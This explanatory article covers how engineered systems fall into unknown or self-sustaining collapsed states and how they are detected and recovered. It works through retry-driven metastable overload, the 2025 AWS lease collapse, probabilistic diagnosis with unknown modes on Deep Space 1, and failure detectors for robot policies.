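# Recovering from unknown and collapsed system states: detection, warning, return and escalation

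## What are unknown and collapsed states?

Fault tolerance is the branch of engineering that tries to keep a system useful when part of it goes wrong. In the textbook cases, a part stops working, such as when a disk fails or a server loses power. But some systems fail while they keep running. A program may still answer its routine health checks but complete no work, or a machine may enter a condition that none of its designers described. These failures are hard to recover from because the people and programs in charge usually have to act before they know the cause.

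Researchers were late to study these failures. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues explain in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022) that academic work on distributed systems (many computers cooperating over a network) historically assumed that a broken component either halts (fail-stop) or may behave arbitrarily (Byzantine). As cloud services grew larger than any before them, other kinds of failure appeared, including hardware that slows down without stopping.

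### States, modes and a heating controller

A system's *state* is everything about it at a given moment that affects what it does next. A heating controller, for example, reads the room temperature from a sensor, compares it with the temperature the occupants have chosen, and opens or closes a valve that lets hot water into the radiators. Its state includes the latest reading, the position of the valve, the timers in its program and the condition of the wiring. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), similarly define a system's total state as its computation, communication, stored information, interconnection and physical condition.

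Even this device has too many states to list, so its designers describe groups of them. An *operating mode* is a range of conditions in which a system behaves in one recognisable way, such as heating or standby. It is a *known mode* if someone has described and tested that behaviour, so that people know what to expect and other systems can be designed to work with it. Known modes include those with reduced function. Siemens' *Temperature out of range* describes a thermostat that enters a "Protection mode" when its internal sensor fails, but continues with the internal sensor when only the optional external one breaks.

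A *safe state* is a known mode in which the system can wait without causing serious harm. FAME's *Safe state* (2025), part of a glossary for automated driving, cites a similar definition from the car-safety standard ISO 26262, which describes an operating mode, after a failure, that carries no unreasonable level of risk. For a heating controller, the obvious choice is to turn the heat off. Danfoss's ECtemp Smart thermostat has a circuit that does this if the sensor comes loose or short-circuits. Turning the heat off is safe on most days, but in a hard frost it can burst the pipes, and a controller manual on ManualsOnline warns that frost protection stops working when a sensor fails. So whether a state is safe depends partly on the weather and on how long the system has to stay there.

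Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish between fault, error and failure, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. The *fault* is the cause, such as a broken wire. The *error* is the resulting incorrect part of the state, here a false temperature reading. The *failure* occurs when the service itself goes wrong and the room gets cold.

### Four conditions that look alike from the sofa

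A broken sensor wire is a foreseen fault. The circuit detects the break, and the program follows the rule for it. The manual on ManualsOnline gives a rule for each sensor. Without the outdoor sensor, the controller aims for water at 50 °C, or at the maximum setting if that is lower. Without the flow sensor, it keeps working with the valve at 30 percent.

An *unknown state* fits none of the modes the designers described. Suppose the sensor sends its readings over a wireless link, the link drops, and the program keeps the last value it received, 19 °C, when the occupants want 20 °C. Nothing has short-circuited and 19 °C is an ordinary reading, so no rule applies, and the valve stays open while the room passes 28 °C. *Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) explains why careful design cannot rule such states out. Designers reason about an abstract model of a program, but the running system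 also includes hardware, an operating system and libraries, and it can physically reach many states that the model leaves out.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had a large outage on October 19 and 20, 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a program that updates the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Three copies of the program ran independently as a precaution. One copy was unusually delayed and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date. This left the database's regional address empty and the records so inconsistent that no copy could apply a new set. Operators had to repair the records by hand.

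A *collapsed state* is one in which a system still runs but does little or no useful work and does not recover on its own. For example, a building's heating sensor fails overnight, and the controller turns the heat off, as designed. By morning the building is cold and someone has replaced the sensor. The controller starts the boiler, but its program cancels any start that has not brought the water to temperature within ten minutes, lets the boiler cool, and tries again. The water normally needs eight minutes, but in a building this cold it needs fifteen, so the boiler burns gas all day without ever heating a room. The sensor failure was the trigger, and the cancelled starts are the sustaining effect, which is the feedback that keeps the system collapsed after the trigger is gone.

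AWS ran into the same pattern later that night. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease, a registration that expires unless renewed, for every physical server that runs customers' virtual machines. It can start new virtual machines only on servers with a valid lease. Leases lapsed while the database was unreachable. When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the manager had so many leases to re-establish that the attempts timed out, and it queued them again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established procedure for the situation, so the state was for practical purposes unknown as well as collapsed. They tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines running the manager. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

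Researchers call a self-sustaining failure metastable. Bronson and colleagues introduced this class of failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). Metastable failures usually take the form of overload, but *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept oscillating.

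In a *crash*, the controller's processor stops. The display goes dark, so anyone who looks at it knows that the device has failed and that the first thing to try is switching it off and on again. Restarting puts the program at the beginning of its start-up sequence, which is a known mode. A clear failure also helps other machines respond correctly. The AWS website where customers file support requests gets account data from a subsystem, and AWS had designed the site to bypass that subsystem if its responses were unsuccessful. During the outage, the subsystem returned invalid responses instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers. If the subsystem had crashed, the bypass would presumably have worked.

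Lou, Huang and Smith (2020), in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, studied failures in which part of a program breaks but its process keeps running. They collected 100 such failures from the bug trackers of five widely used server programs, excluding every case in which the whole process had stopped. Existing mechanisms quickly detect those total failures and restart the program. In 48 of the partial failures, some function was stuck although the process could still send its heartbeat, the regular signal that shows it is running. In 13, a module became what they call a "zombie", with no defined way of failing. Sixty-eight did not clear without a restart or a repair. Lou and colleagues sampled only critical tickets, so these shares describe serious failures.

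That advantage holds only where a restart is possible and helps. A flight computer that stops working in mid-air is a hard case. In one outage of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates other programs, operators restarted the faulty process, but the symptom quickly came back.

### Monitor, judge, respond, check

Looking after a system is a repeating process. A *monitor*, which may be a person, a program or a device, watches the system and judges what state it is in. The monitor, or someone it alerts, responds. The next step is to check whether the response worked. If it did not, the process repeats, often with a stronger response.

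Maico's *Safety shutdown*, a page of instructions for a ventilation unit, covers detection, warning, return and escalation in one short procedure. The owner acknowledges the fault message, waits ten minutes because the control takes that long to react to a failed temperature sensor, and then checks whether the temperature value is plausible. If the error is still there, the owner calls a specialist installer. This last step is *escalation*, which means passing a problem to a person or system with more authority, knowledge or means to act.

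Heating and ventilation equipment also illustrates the main responses:

- Wait, if the trouble may pass. Maico's ten minutes serve this purpose.
- Return to a known mode, either normal running or a reduced one, like the Siemens thermostat on its remaining sensor.
- Warn. This changes nothing in the system itself but brings in others. An air-handling unit in Systemair's *Access 5.x* raises an alarm while it runs on preset outputs, and resumes normal operation when the sensor's connection returns.
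- Hand over control, for example to an occupant who works the valve by hand.
- Halt. Maico's unit shuts down completely if the air it supplies gets as cold as 5 °C, and starts up by itself once that air is back at 10 °C.

A system can do several of these at once, and none of them is right in every situation. *Defining safe system response to changes*, part of the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems, notes that returning control to an operator may be the safest response to some changes but unsafe for others. For example, handover could be unsafe if it relies on a sleeping occupant to work a valve.

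The monitor can also be wrong. Later in the AWS outage, an automatic health checker began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived. Healthy equipment failed the test, dropped out of service, passed the next test and came back. The constant switching overloaded the checker and delayed its tests, so the system automatically removed more capacity. Engineers stopped the cycle at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic removal.

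### Acting without a diagnosis

Most recovery plans start from a list of faults. With the sensor-by-sensor manual, for example, operators find the broken part and then look up the response. Avižienis and colleagues state the general rule that how designers choose to detect and handle errors depends strongly on which faults they assumed, and that protection falls short where the real faults differ. In an unknown state, nobody has identified the fault, so nobody knows which of the manual's responses applies.

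Diagnosing a failure can take too long when the problem is urgent, such as a building without heating in January. Across the 100 failures that Lou and colleagues studied, the median diagnosis took six days and five hours. Some of the causes were simple, but confusing symptoms had misled the developers.

It is often easier to tell whether the system is recovering, and whether it is recovering fast enough. A monitor can do this with a description of the state the system should be in and some measure of how far it is from that state, even if the cause is unknown. In the cold building, an ordinary wall thermometer is enough. If the rooms were at 9 °C at seven in the morning and are still at 9 °C at nine, the heating is not recovering, whether the cause is the sensor, the boiler or the ten-minute rule. If they have warmed to 11 °C, it is recovering, and at that rate they will reach 20 °C at about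 six in the evening. Someone can then decide whether that is soon enough.

Computer scientists call a system self-stabilising if it returns to a set of good states from whatever state a shock has left it in, and stays there unless another shock arrives. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe the return with a potential function, which assigns each state a number for its distance from the good states. For the heated room, the function could be V = |20 − T|, where T is the temperature in °C. They also designed a new server manager for the gaming platform and proved that it avoids metastable failures, without using knowledge of the fault that caused the original incident. The proof covers any fault that a stated range of shocks can set off, but not shocks outside that range. They call the method a modest first step, though *Metastable failures in distributed systems* had listed systematic protection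 against unknown failures of this kind as an open problem in 2021.

In practice, engineers already tend to restore service before they explain the failure. Avižienis and colleagues note that engineers usually correct design faults offline, after restoring service. Candea and Fox go further and accept restarting a component on suspicion alone, provided that restarting causes little disruption, since letting a faulty component run may do more harm than restarting a working one.

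Monitoring the return can miss some failures. A monitor that relies on the frozen sensor will keep reading 19 °C and reporting that the room is nearly warm enough. Other failures have no distance that a monitor can measure. Fifteen of the 100 cases in Lou and colleagues' sample were silent failures, which lost or corrupted data or gave wrong results. A monitor that only counts results cannot detect whether they are wrong.

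### AI agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text in response to its input. An *AI agent* is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test, uses a tool to do it, reads the result and chooses again, until it stops. At each step the model takes in the record of the task so far, unless the surrounding software has shortened it. The agent's state therefore includes everything it has written so far and whatever it has changed in files and accounts. A wrong conclusion from the second step can still be in the record at the fiftieth and influence the next action. The work can go wrong without a crash, because the model can continue to produce fluent text and plausible actions. Restarting an agent is also less simple than restarting a heating controller, because clearing the record removes everything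 useful the agent had found out along with the mistake, and leaves the changed files as they are.

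## Why does a collapsed system stay down after the cause has gone?

The building in the heating example stayed cold after someone replaced the sensor, because the controller kept cancelling its own boiler starts. Metastable failures in large computer systems are similar. *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, by the AWS engineer Marc Brooker, quotes Bronson and colleagues' definition, in which a trigger makes a system "enter a bad state that persists even when the trigger is removed".

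Bronson and colleagues distinguish three conditions. In the *stable* condition, the load is low enough that the system recovers by itself from any temporary overload. In the *vulnerable* condition, the system still works normally, but a temporary overload can tip it into the third condition, *collapse*. They regard the feedback that sustains the collapse as the root cause, because many different triggers can lead to the same collapse. If an engineer fixes only the trigger, another trigger can start the same feedback.

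### The retry calculation

The most common sustaining effect is the retry. A client (any program that sends requests to a server) waits a set time for an answer, called the timeout, and sends the request again if none arrives. This works well if the network has lost a single message, but if the server is only slow, the second copy adds to the work that is slowing it down.

Huang and colleagues give the example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Background interference cuts its capacity to 600, so a queue forms and grows by 100 requests a second. The example does not include a timeout, so suppose that clients time out after three seconds. At 600 requests a second, the wait reaches three seconds when the queue reaches 1,800 requests, which takes 18 seconds. If the interference stopped after ten seconds, 1,000 requests would be waiting, and the restored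 server would clear them in a little over three seconds.

If the interference lasts longer, clients start to time out. Each one resends its request, which doubles the load to 1,400 requests a second. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000 a second, but 1,400 requests still arrive. The queue grows by 400 a second, so waits stay longer than three seconds and the clients keep retrying.

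The server works at full speed throughout, but mostly on requests whose senders have stopped waiting. Engineers therefore distinguish throughput, all the work a system completes, from *goodput*, the useful part. In this kind of collapse, which Brooker describes as "Up, but down," throughput can look excellent while goodput is close to zero.

The condition for staying down follows from these numbers. Let L be the normal load, C the normal capacity and w the amplification, which is the number of times clients send each request on average. After the trigger has gone, the server remains overloaded if

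L × w ≥ C.

The doubled load is 700 × 2 = 1,400 requests a second, which exceeds the capacity of 1,000. To recover, operators have to cut incoming requests below C / w = 1,000 / 2 = 500 a second. That means turning away more than 200 of the 700 requests each second, although the server handled all 700 before the trigger. At 400 incoming requests a second, the doubled load is 800, leaving 200 a second of spare capacity, enough to clear a backlog of 12,000 in a minute. Once answers arrive within three seconds again, the retries stop and operators can let the full 700 back in.

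Operators could also raise capacity above 1,400, or reduce the amplification below 1,000 / 700, about 1.43, for instance by making most clients stop retrying. No load is safe if retries are unlimited, but Huang and colleagues point out that a limit of two retries keeps the amplification to at most three, which would put the safe load in this example at 333.

The general formula also covers overloads that reduce the server's capacity. It divides normal capacity by the largest factor by which load can grow and by the largest factor by which capacity can shrink. If overload also halved the example server's capacity, the safe load would fall from 500 to 250.

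The formula assumes the worst case, so a smaller cut is sometimes enough. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer before retrying, up to three times. After a spike to 20 requests a second that lasted 200 seconds, the queue was still full 600 seconds later. The formula gives a safe load of 10 / 4 = 2.5 requests a second, but throttling arrivals to 8 a second let the server recover quickly. This is probably because the queue held only about 100 requests, a wait of about ten seconds, so a modest cut brought many answers back within nine seconds.

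### How small the difference can be

Whether a vulnerable system collapses depends on its load and on the size and length of the trigger. Huang and colleagues tested this on a MongoDB database running as three copies on rented cloud servers. Clients waited three seconds and retried up to four times. The trigger was a temporary cut in the processor time available to the main copy.

| Processor time removed | Length of the cut | Normal load (requests a second) | Result |
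|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Stayed down |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that stayed down, clients made around 20,000 attempts a second, about three times the normal rate, and goodput fell by about 90 percent to 600. The researchers continued the runs for 500 seconds to rule out a late recovery. A difference of two percentage points of processor time, or of one second, separated recovery from collapse, though the exact boundary may vary because they show only one run for each setting. An operator watching the first ten seconds would have had little chance of telling these cases apart.

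A sustaining effect can also work without retries. Huang and colleagues describe a test at Twitter in which engineers deliberately raised the load on a core service. Waiting jobs took up memory, so as the queue grew, the service spent more time on garbage collection, which finds and frees unused memory. That left less processor time for the jobs, and the queue grew further. Operators began to cut the load 83 minutes into the record and cut it further at 106 minutes. The load was then more than 20 percent lower than it had been before the peak, but the queue was more than 50 percent longer and the share of successful requests was still falling. The service recovered only when operators restarted it. They could not tell from their screens what load was safe, and Huang and colleagues give this uncertainty as one reason recoveries take so long.

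### What incident reports show

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. They added the Twitter case from inside knowledge. At least four of 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable. The failures they list lasted from about ten minutes to 73.5 hours, most commonly four to ten hours.

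Engineers' mistakes, such as faulty configurations and undetected bugs, accounted for about 45 percent of the triggers. Load spikes contributed to about 35 percent of incidents, and 45 percent of incidents had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Operators directly reduced the load in more than 55 percent of cases, and in others they restarted machines or changed a policy.

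The survey is useful mainly as evidence that the same pattern recurs in companies of very different sizes. Its figures do not give a failure rate, because companies publish reports mainly on serious outages. Many reports also gave so little detail that the researchers had to judge for themselves whether a sustaining effect was present, and they mark several of the 21 as only plausible.

Some repairs made the feedback stronger, which also supports treating the sustaining effect as the root cause. After an outage at Spotify in 2013, engineers added detailed logging of failed requests to understand the retries. In a second outage that year, the logging made every retry take more work and added to the overload. In 2014, servers of SimpleDB, an AWS database, overloaded a locking service with retries, then gave up and took themselves out of service. Engineers blamed the outage on the servers giving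 up, and decided that the servers should keep retrying. As the calculation shows, no load is safe when retries are unlimited.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues object that this whole account describes symptoms. They attribute the failure to components that each respond sensibly to a shock but disturb one another, and to scheduling, the order in which the system does its work, which keeps favouring the disturbance. In their simulated retry storm, the server spends its time acknowledging retries of requests it has already served while new requests wait. Either of two changes ends the failure without turning any customer away. Clients can wait longer before each successive retry, or the server can avoid that extra delay by keeping retries in a separate queue and handling original requests first.

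The simulation is very simple, with one server and an unlimited queue, and the better remedy requires a server that can distinguish retries from original requests. But the criticism is useful to designers, because amplification is fixed in the formula when in fact the order of work can change it. Operators can rarely rewrite the scheduler during an outage, so for them reducing the load is still more practical.

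### The lease collapse at Amazon

In the AWS outage of October 19 and 20, 2025, the retries came from inside the system. The DynamoDB database became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. DropletWorkflow Manager, the program that holds the server leases, must complete a check of each server every few minutes, and these checks depended on DynamoDB. The checks began to fail, and the leases ran out over the next two and a half hours. Virtual machines already running continued normally, but fewer and fewer servers could start new ones.

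DynamoDB's addresses were correct again at 2:25 a.m., which removed the trigger, but the manager's attempts to renew the leases kept timing out and going back into the queue. According to AWS, customers who asked for new virtual machines received "insufficient capacity" errors.

The engineers had no recovery procedure, so they worked carefully to avoid causing more damage and did not begin the throttling and restarts that ended the collapse until 4:14 a.m. The restarts emptied the queues, so new attempts could finish before timing out, and the last leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

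The collapse lasted three hours and three minutes, longer than the database failure that triggered it. AWS's account omits the number of servers and the length of the timeout, so an outsider cannot calculate how far the engineers had to cut the load. The remedy still fits the calculation, because throttling lowered the load and the restarts removed the backlog.

New virtual machines started to launch again at 5:28 a.m., but the throttling still caused many requests to fail. A large backlog of delayed work then reached Network Manager, which sends network settings to virtual machines. It was running late by 6:21 a.m., and the delays set off the load-balancer failovers. Network Manager caught up at 10:36 a.m. Engineers began to relax the throttles at 11:23 a.m., and launches were fully normal at 1:50 p.m., more than eleven hours after the database came back.

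AWS has since promised tests of lease recovery to add to its existing large-scale tests. It also plans to use queue length to limit the work entering the systems that distribute network settings.

### Predicting which systems are vulnerable

Testing for this kind of failure takes a lot of time and computing, because a collapse may appear only at a particular combination of load, queue length, timeout and retry limit. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sequence of tools that starts with a mathematical model, which needs little of either, and ends with a stress test of the real service.

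The model describes a server by the number of requests in its queue and the number waiting to be retried. For every pair of these numbers, it calculates the most likely next change. A chart shows these changes as arrows, with one region where the queue tends to empty and another where it tends to fill. The chart takes milliseconds to produce, so an engineer can try many settings. The engineer can then test promising cases in a simulator, which takes minutes, and in an emulator running on real cloud machines, which takes hours.

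Researchers simulated a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds and retry up to five times. Because each request can lead to six attempts, the load is guaranteed to be safe only up to 10 / 6, or about 1.7 requests a second, which is well below the normal load. The simulation ran for five minutes at normal load, ten minutes at 15 requests a second, and then thirty minutes at 5 again. The server never recovered when its queue had room for 150 requests, but it did when the queue had room for 35.

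The timeout explains the difference. The last request in a queue of 35 waits about 3.5 seconds, so the client is still waiting when the answer comes. In a queue of 150, it waits 15 seconds, and by then the client has long since sent another copy. Longer queues are meant to prevent refusals during a surge, but this one made the collapse possible.

The model can also estimate how long a recovery will take. Alvaro and colleagues prove that in their model a full queue always empties eventually, because chance will produce enough quiet moments in a row. A system is metastable if emptying the queue takes far longer than the queue's ordinary fluctuations. "Permanent" overload therefore means overload that lasts longer than anyone can wait.

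The predictions are still approximate. After the surge, retries made up a 20 percent higher share of requests in the emulator than in the simulator, and Isaacs and colleagues had not yet found out why. They had simulated at most three connected services. They also report that operators give the results little weight until a stress test on the real service confirms them. So far, the method is mainly useful for choosing which stress test to run, and AWS is already using it to advise teams on settings to avoid. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches another simple model for predicting whether a system has metastable states.

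### Why operators accept the risk

Operators could avoid these collapses by always staying below the safe load, but this would be expensive. The server in the retry example normally receives 700 requests a second and can handle 1,000. To be safe, it would need a capacity of more than 1,400, which is 40 percent above what it has. If clients could retry twice, it would need more than 2,100.

Caches make the gap much larger. A cache keeps copies of recent answers so that most requests never reach the database. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90 percent of requests, it can support 3,000. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database. Its answers then arrive too late for the application to store them, so the cache stays empty even after the cache servers are working again. To be safe without the cache, the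 operator would have to pay for ten times the database capacity and leave most of it idle on ordinary days.

Some operators do keep that much in reserve. One cluster in the survey ran at 10 to 30 percent of its capacity, and it recovered by itself as soon as a severe trigger had gone. But Charapko (2024), in *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, argues that avoiding the vulnerable condition is sometimes impossible and otherwise wastes resources. He recommends accepting the condition and reducing the risk by designing systems to tolerate common triggers and giving the weakest components extra protection. These components are often databases, because it is hard to add capacity quickly to a component that stores data.

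Adding machines automatically when load rises is a possible compromise. Brooker considers this a good option for most applications, particularly small ones that run on a much larger shared platform with spare capacity. But Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether automatic scaling could react fast enough to the loss of a cache that answers 99 percent of requests, which multiplies the database load by a hundred.

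The risk can also grow without anyone deciding to accept it. Brooker describes a team that reviews its error rate every week. Adding retries lowers the rate because a second attempt hides most small faults, so the team concludes that the system has improved. The retries also raise the amplification and lower the safe load, but the weekly error rate doesn't show either change.

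## How can a system recognise a state its designers did not describe?

A monitor can compare a system only with states that somebody has described. If a fault is not on its list of known faults, the monitor may report the closest match or no fault at all. To recognise an unknown state, it needs a way to detect that the system matches none of the descriptions.

### Diagnosis as a choice of modes

Model-based diagnosis starts from a description of how a device should behave. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) treats the task as finding where the device differs from that description. A program calculates what each sensor should read if every component works, compares this with the actual readings, and looks for components whose failure would explain any mismatch. It does not need to know how a component has failed, because a component is faulty if its correct behaviour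 contradicts the readings.

This approach copes with unforeseen faults, but it ignores much of what a repairer knows. As de Kleer and Williams (1989) note in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes*, in such a program a light bulb is as likely to become permanently lit, even when disconnected, as to burn out. They therefore gave each component several modes, some correct and some faulty. A valve, for instance, may be open, closed, clogged or leaky. Each mode predicts certain readings and has a prior probability, which is how likely it is before anyone looks at the readings. A diagnosis assigns one mode to every component so that the predictions fit the sensor readings. Several diagnoses usually fit, and the program ranks them by probability.

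They also gave every component an *unknown mode*, which has no description of behaviour and so predicts nothing that a reading could contradict. Earlier programs that met an unforeseen fault requested useless measurements or stopped without a diagnosis, but theirs could report that a particular component was behaving in an unknown way. The unknown mode has a low prior, 1 in 1,000 in their worked example, because otherwise it would compete with good explanations of ordinary faults.

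### A worked example

Suppose a heating controller measures the temperature of the water in the pipes and sorts the readings into 20 bands of 5 °C, from 0 to 100 °C. The boiler has been off for a day, but the reading is between 70 and 75 °C. The controller's program can choose from three modes: normal running, in which the water should be near room temperature; a broken sensor wire, the known fault, in which the reading should be at the bottom of the scale; and an unknown mode.

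Bayes' rule gives the probability of each mode after the reading. It multiplies the mode's prior probability by the likelihood, which is the probability of this reading if the system is in that mode, and divides the result by the sum of these products for all the modes.

De Kleer and Williams assume that every possible reading is equally likely in the unknown mode, so with 20 bands each has a likelihood of 1/20, or 0.05. They assign a likelihood of zero to a reading that contradicts a mode, which rules the mode out. This example uses very small likelihoods instead of zero because real sensors occasionally produce strange readings.

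| Mode | Prior | Likelihood of the reading | Product | Probability after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 | 13% |
| Known fault | 0.099 | 0.0001 | 0.0000099 | 14% |
| Unknown | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 73% |

The probability of the unknown mode rises from 0.1 percent to 73 percent because the reading, though unlikely under that mode, is far less likely under the other two. The cause could be a solar water heater that someone has connected to the same pipes, a possibility the controller's designers never considered.

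The result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can measure how often unforeseen things happen. If the prior of normal running stays at 0.90 and the known fault takes up the difference, the answer changes as follows:

| Prior of the unknown mode | Its probability after the reading | Most probable mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | Known fault |
| 1 in 10,000 | 21% | Known fault |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73% | Unknown |
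| 1 in 100 | 97% | Unknown |

The probability of the unknown mode passes 50 percent at a prior of about 1 in 2,600. More evidence can make up for a prior that is too low. If the prior is 1 in 10,000 and a second sensor gives an equally improbable reading, the probability rises from 21 percent to more than 99 percent. The second reading has to be independent, because reading the same faulty sensor again adds almost nothing.

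Evidence can also make the unknown mode less likely. De Kleer and Williams work through a circuit of three inverters, which turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. After one wrong output, each inverter has a 2.7 percent chance of being in its unknown mode. A second test gives the output that the known faults predict, and the chance falls to 1.4 percent.

The number of possible diagnoses grows very quickly with the number of parts. The largest test circuits had 400 parts with four modes each, which allows 4⁴⁰⁰ combinations. The program therefore usually follows about five leading diagnoses and drops any that is less than a hundredth as probable as the best. In the heating example, the program would consider the unknown mode only after a strange reading had made the other modes improbable.

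De Kleer and Williams report that Peter Struss argued against both the probabilities and the unknown mode, and preferred to introduce specific fault modes only when needed. They concede that components do not always fail independently and that the equal likelihoods are sometimes wrong. The calculation is therefore better at showing that the known modes fit badly than at giving an exact probability. It also does not help choose a repair, because the unknown mode predicts nothing.

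### Livingstone on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let an experimental program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a spacecraft for testing new technology. Remote Agent had a planner, an executive that sent commands to carry out the plans, and Livingstone, which worked out the state of the hardware and suggested repairs. Livingstone's search for the most probable hardware modes followed de Kleer and Williams.

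*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the process with the camera. When the executive sends a command to switch the camera on, Livingstone predicts what the switch sensor and the current sensor should show. If the readings differ, Livingstone looks for the most probable set of component modes that explains them. The executive then requests a repair, and Livingstone searches the same model for the most efficient way to reach the required state. It might recommend repeating the command or resetting a device. If every repair fails, the executive puts the spacecraft into a standby state and requests a new plan from the planner.

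Livingstone could recognise an unforeseen fault only in components that had an unknown mode in its model. Each switch had six described modes and an unknown mode. A thruster had only two modes, normal and unknown, so any misbehaviour counted as unknown. The power buses, which distribute electricity, had no failure modes, not even an unknown one, because the engineers considered a bus failure too deadly and too unlikely to include.

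Engineers simulated faults by feeding in false readings, because they could not count on a real one occurring during the experiment. One was a camera switch stuck in the "on" position. After repeatedly failing to turn it off, Remote Agent treated it as permanently stuck and made a new plan that left the camera on. Another was a communication fault that Livingstone could clear by resetting a device. In a third, Livingstone inferred from an error in the spacecraft's orientation that one of two thruster valves was stuck closed. It could not determine which, but could recommend a way of controlling the spacecraft that worked in either case. All of these faults were already in the model, so the simulations provided little evidence about the unknown mode.

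The flight also produced real failures nobody had foreseen. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) recounts that on the morning of May 18 the engine was still thrusting after Remote Agent should have turned it off. The plan had stopped, but telemetry (data sent to the ground) indicated that Remote Agent was otherwise healthy. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. This deadlock had never occurred in thousands of runs on the ground. Livingstone could not diagnose it because its model covered the spacecraft's hardware but not the software that Livingstone was part of.

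People noticed the problem because an expected command had not arrived, and they found the cause by that afternoon. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a statement from JPL, the NASA laboratory that took part in the experiment, says that Remote Agent itself provided all the clues. Bernard and colleagues say more modestly that detailed telemetry let engineers rule out explanations such as an abandoned plan.

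A second failure came during a shorter run on May 21. A message about the ion engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched its actual state. The mismatch was harmless. Bernard and colleagues note that resending the readings at regular intervals would have avoided it, but they had left this out of the experiment. They never found out why the message was lost.

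Remote Agent met all of its test objectives despite these failures. A later version, Livingstone 2, ran on NASA's EO-1 satellite. According to SpaceNews, Livingstone 2 used a model of how both the satellite's hardware and software should behave, and monitored the program that ran the imaging systems.

### Detecting the unfamiliar in learned systems

An engineer can list the modes of a valve, but it is much harder to list those of a robot controlled by a neural network that has learned from examples how to turn camera images into movements. Researchers call such a controller a *policy*. Engineers have no parts list from which to work out how a policy might fail, so many detectors learn what successful runs look like and measure how far the current run departs from them.

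A system can depart from its expected behaviour without failing. On Deep Space 1, the planner searched for its first plan in a pattern that the team had not seen in ground tests, which worried them. The spacecraft turned out to have a different file of asteroid targets, so the planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, deal with this by combining two signals. One measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are, using two small neural networks that receive the same processed camera images. The first network has random, fixed settings, and the researchers train the second to copy its output on images from successful runs. The outputs nearly agree on familiar images and usually differ on unfamiliar ones, so the researchers use the distance between them as a measure of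 novelty.

The other signal measures uncertainty about what to do. At each step, the detector has the policy generate many possible sequences of movements for the same situation. The warning sign is that these sequences are scattered rather than grouped into a few clear options. A wide spread alone is not a problem, because a robot may reasonably go either left or right around an obstacle. The detector adds up each signal over a short recent period, so that one odd image does not trigger an alarm, and raises the alarm only if both totals are too high.

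The alarm thresholds come from a method called conformal prediction. Researchers record the scores in successful runs and set a limit that a chosen share of those runs, such as 90 percent, stays below. They don't need failed runs, which is useful because causing failures on purpose can damage the robot, and no collection of failures would cover everything that can go wrong.

Römer and colleagues tested the detector on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). They used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. To provoke failures, they changed conditions such as block size and the rope's starting position. The table shows average results for different alarm rules.

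| Alarm when | How the threshold is set | Failures caught | Successful runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | Separately for each moment | 91% | 35% |
| Both signals are high | As a band for the whole run | 72% | 16% |
| Either signal is high | One fixed level | 93% | 57% |
| Either signal is high | Separately for each moment | 100% | 95% |

The version that caught 91 percent of failures raised the alarm, on average, after about 30 percent of the maximum run length, which may leave time to intervene. But it also flagged about one in three successful runs. The last version in the table caught every failure by flagging almost every run.

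Conformal prediction guarantees a limit on how often the detector flags successful runs, but only under the same conditions as the recorded successful runs. It does not limit how many failures the detector misses. The guarantee also does not cover thresholds set separately for each moment, which produced the 91 percent figure. Even the band flagged more successful runs than the 1 to 10 percent the researchers had specified, probably because many test runs took place under changed conditions. The researchers also chose the type of threshold by its results on these same five tasks, so the detector could perform worse on a new task.

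In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested how well failure detectors work when conditions change. They took an existing detector, which reads a policy's internal activity and estimates the risk of failure at each step, and tested it on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. They also trained an improved version on runs with added objects and reworded instructions. They scored the detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

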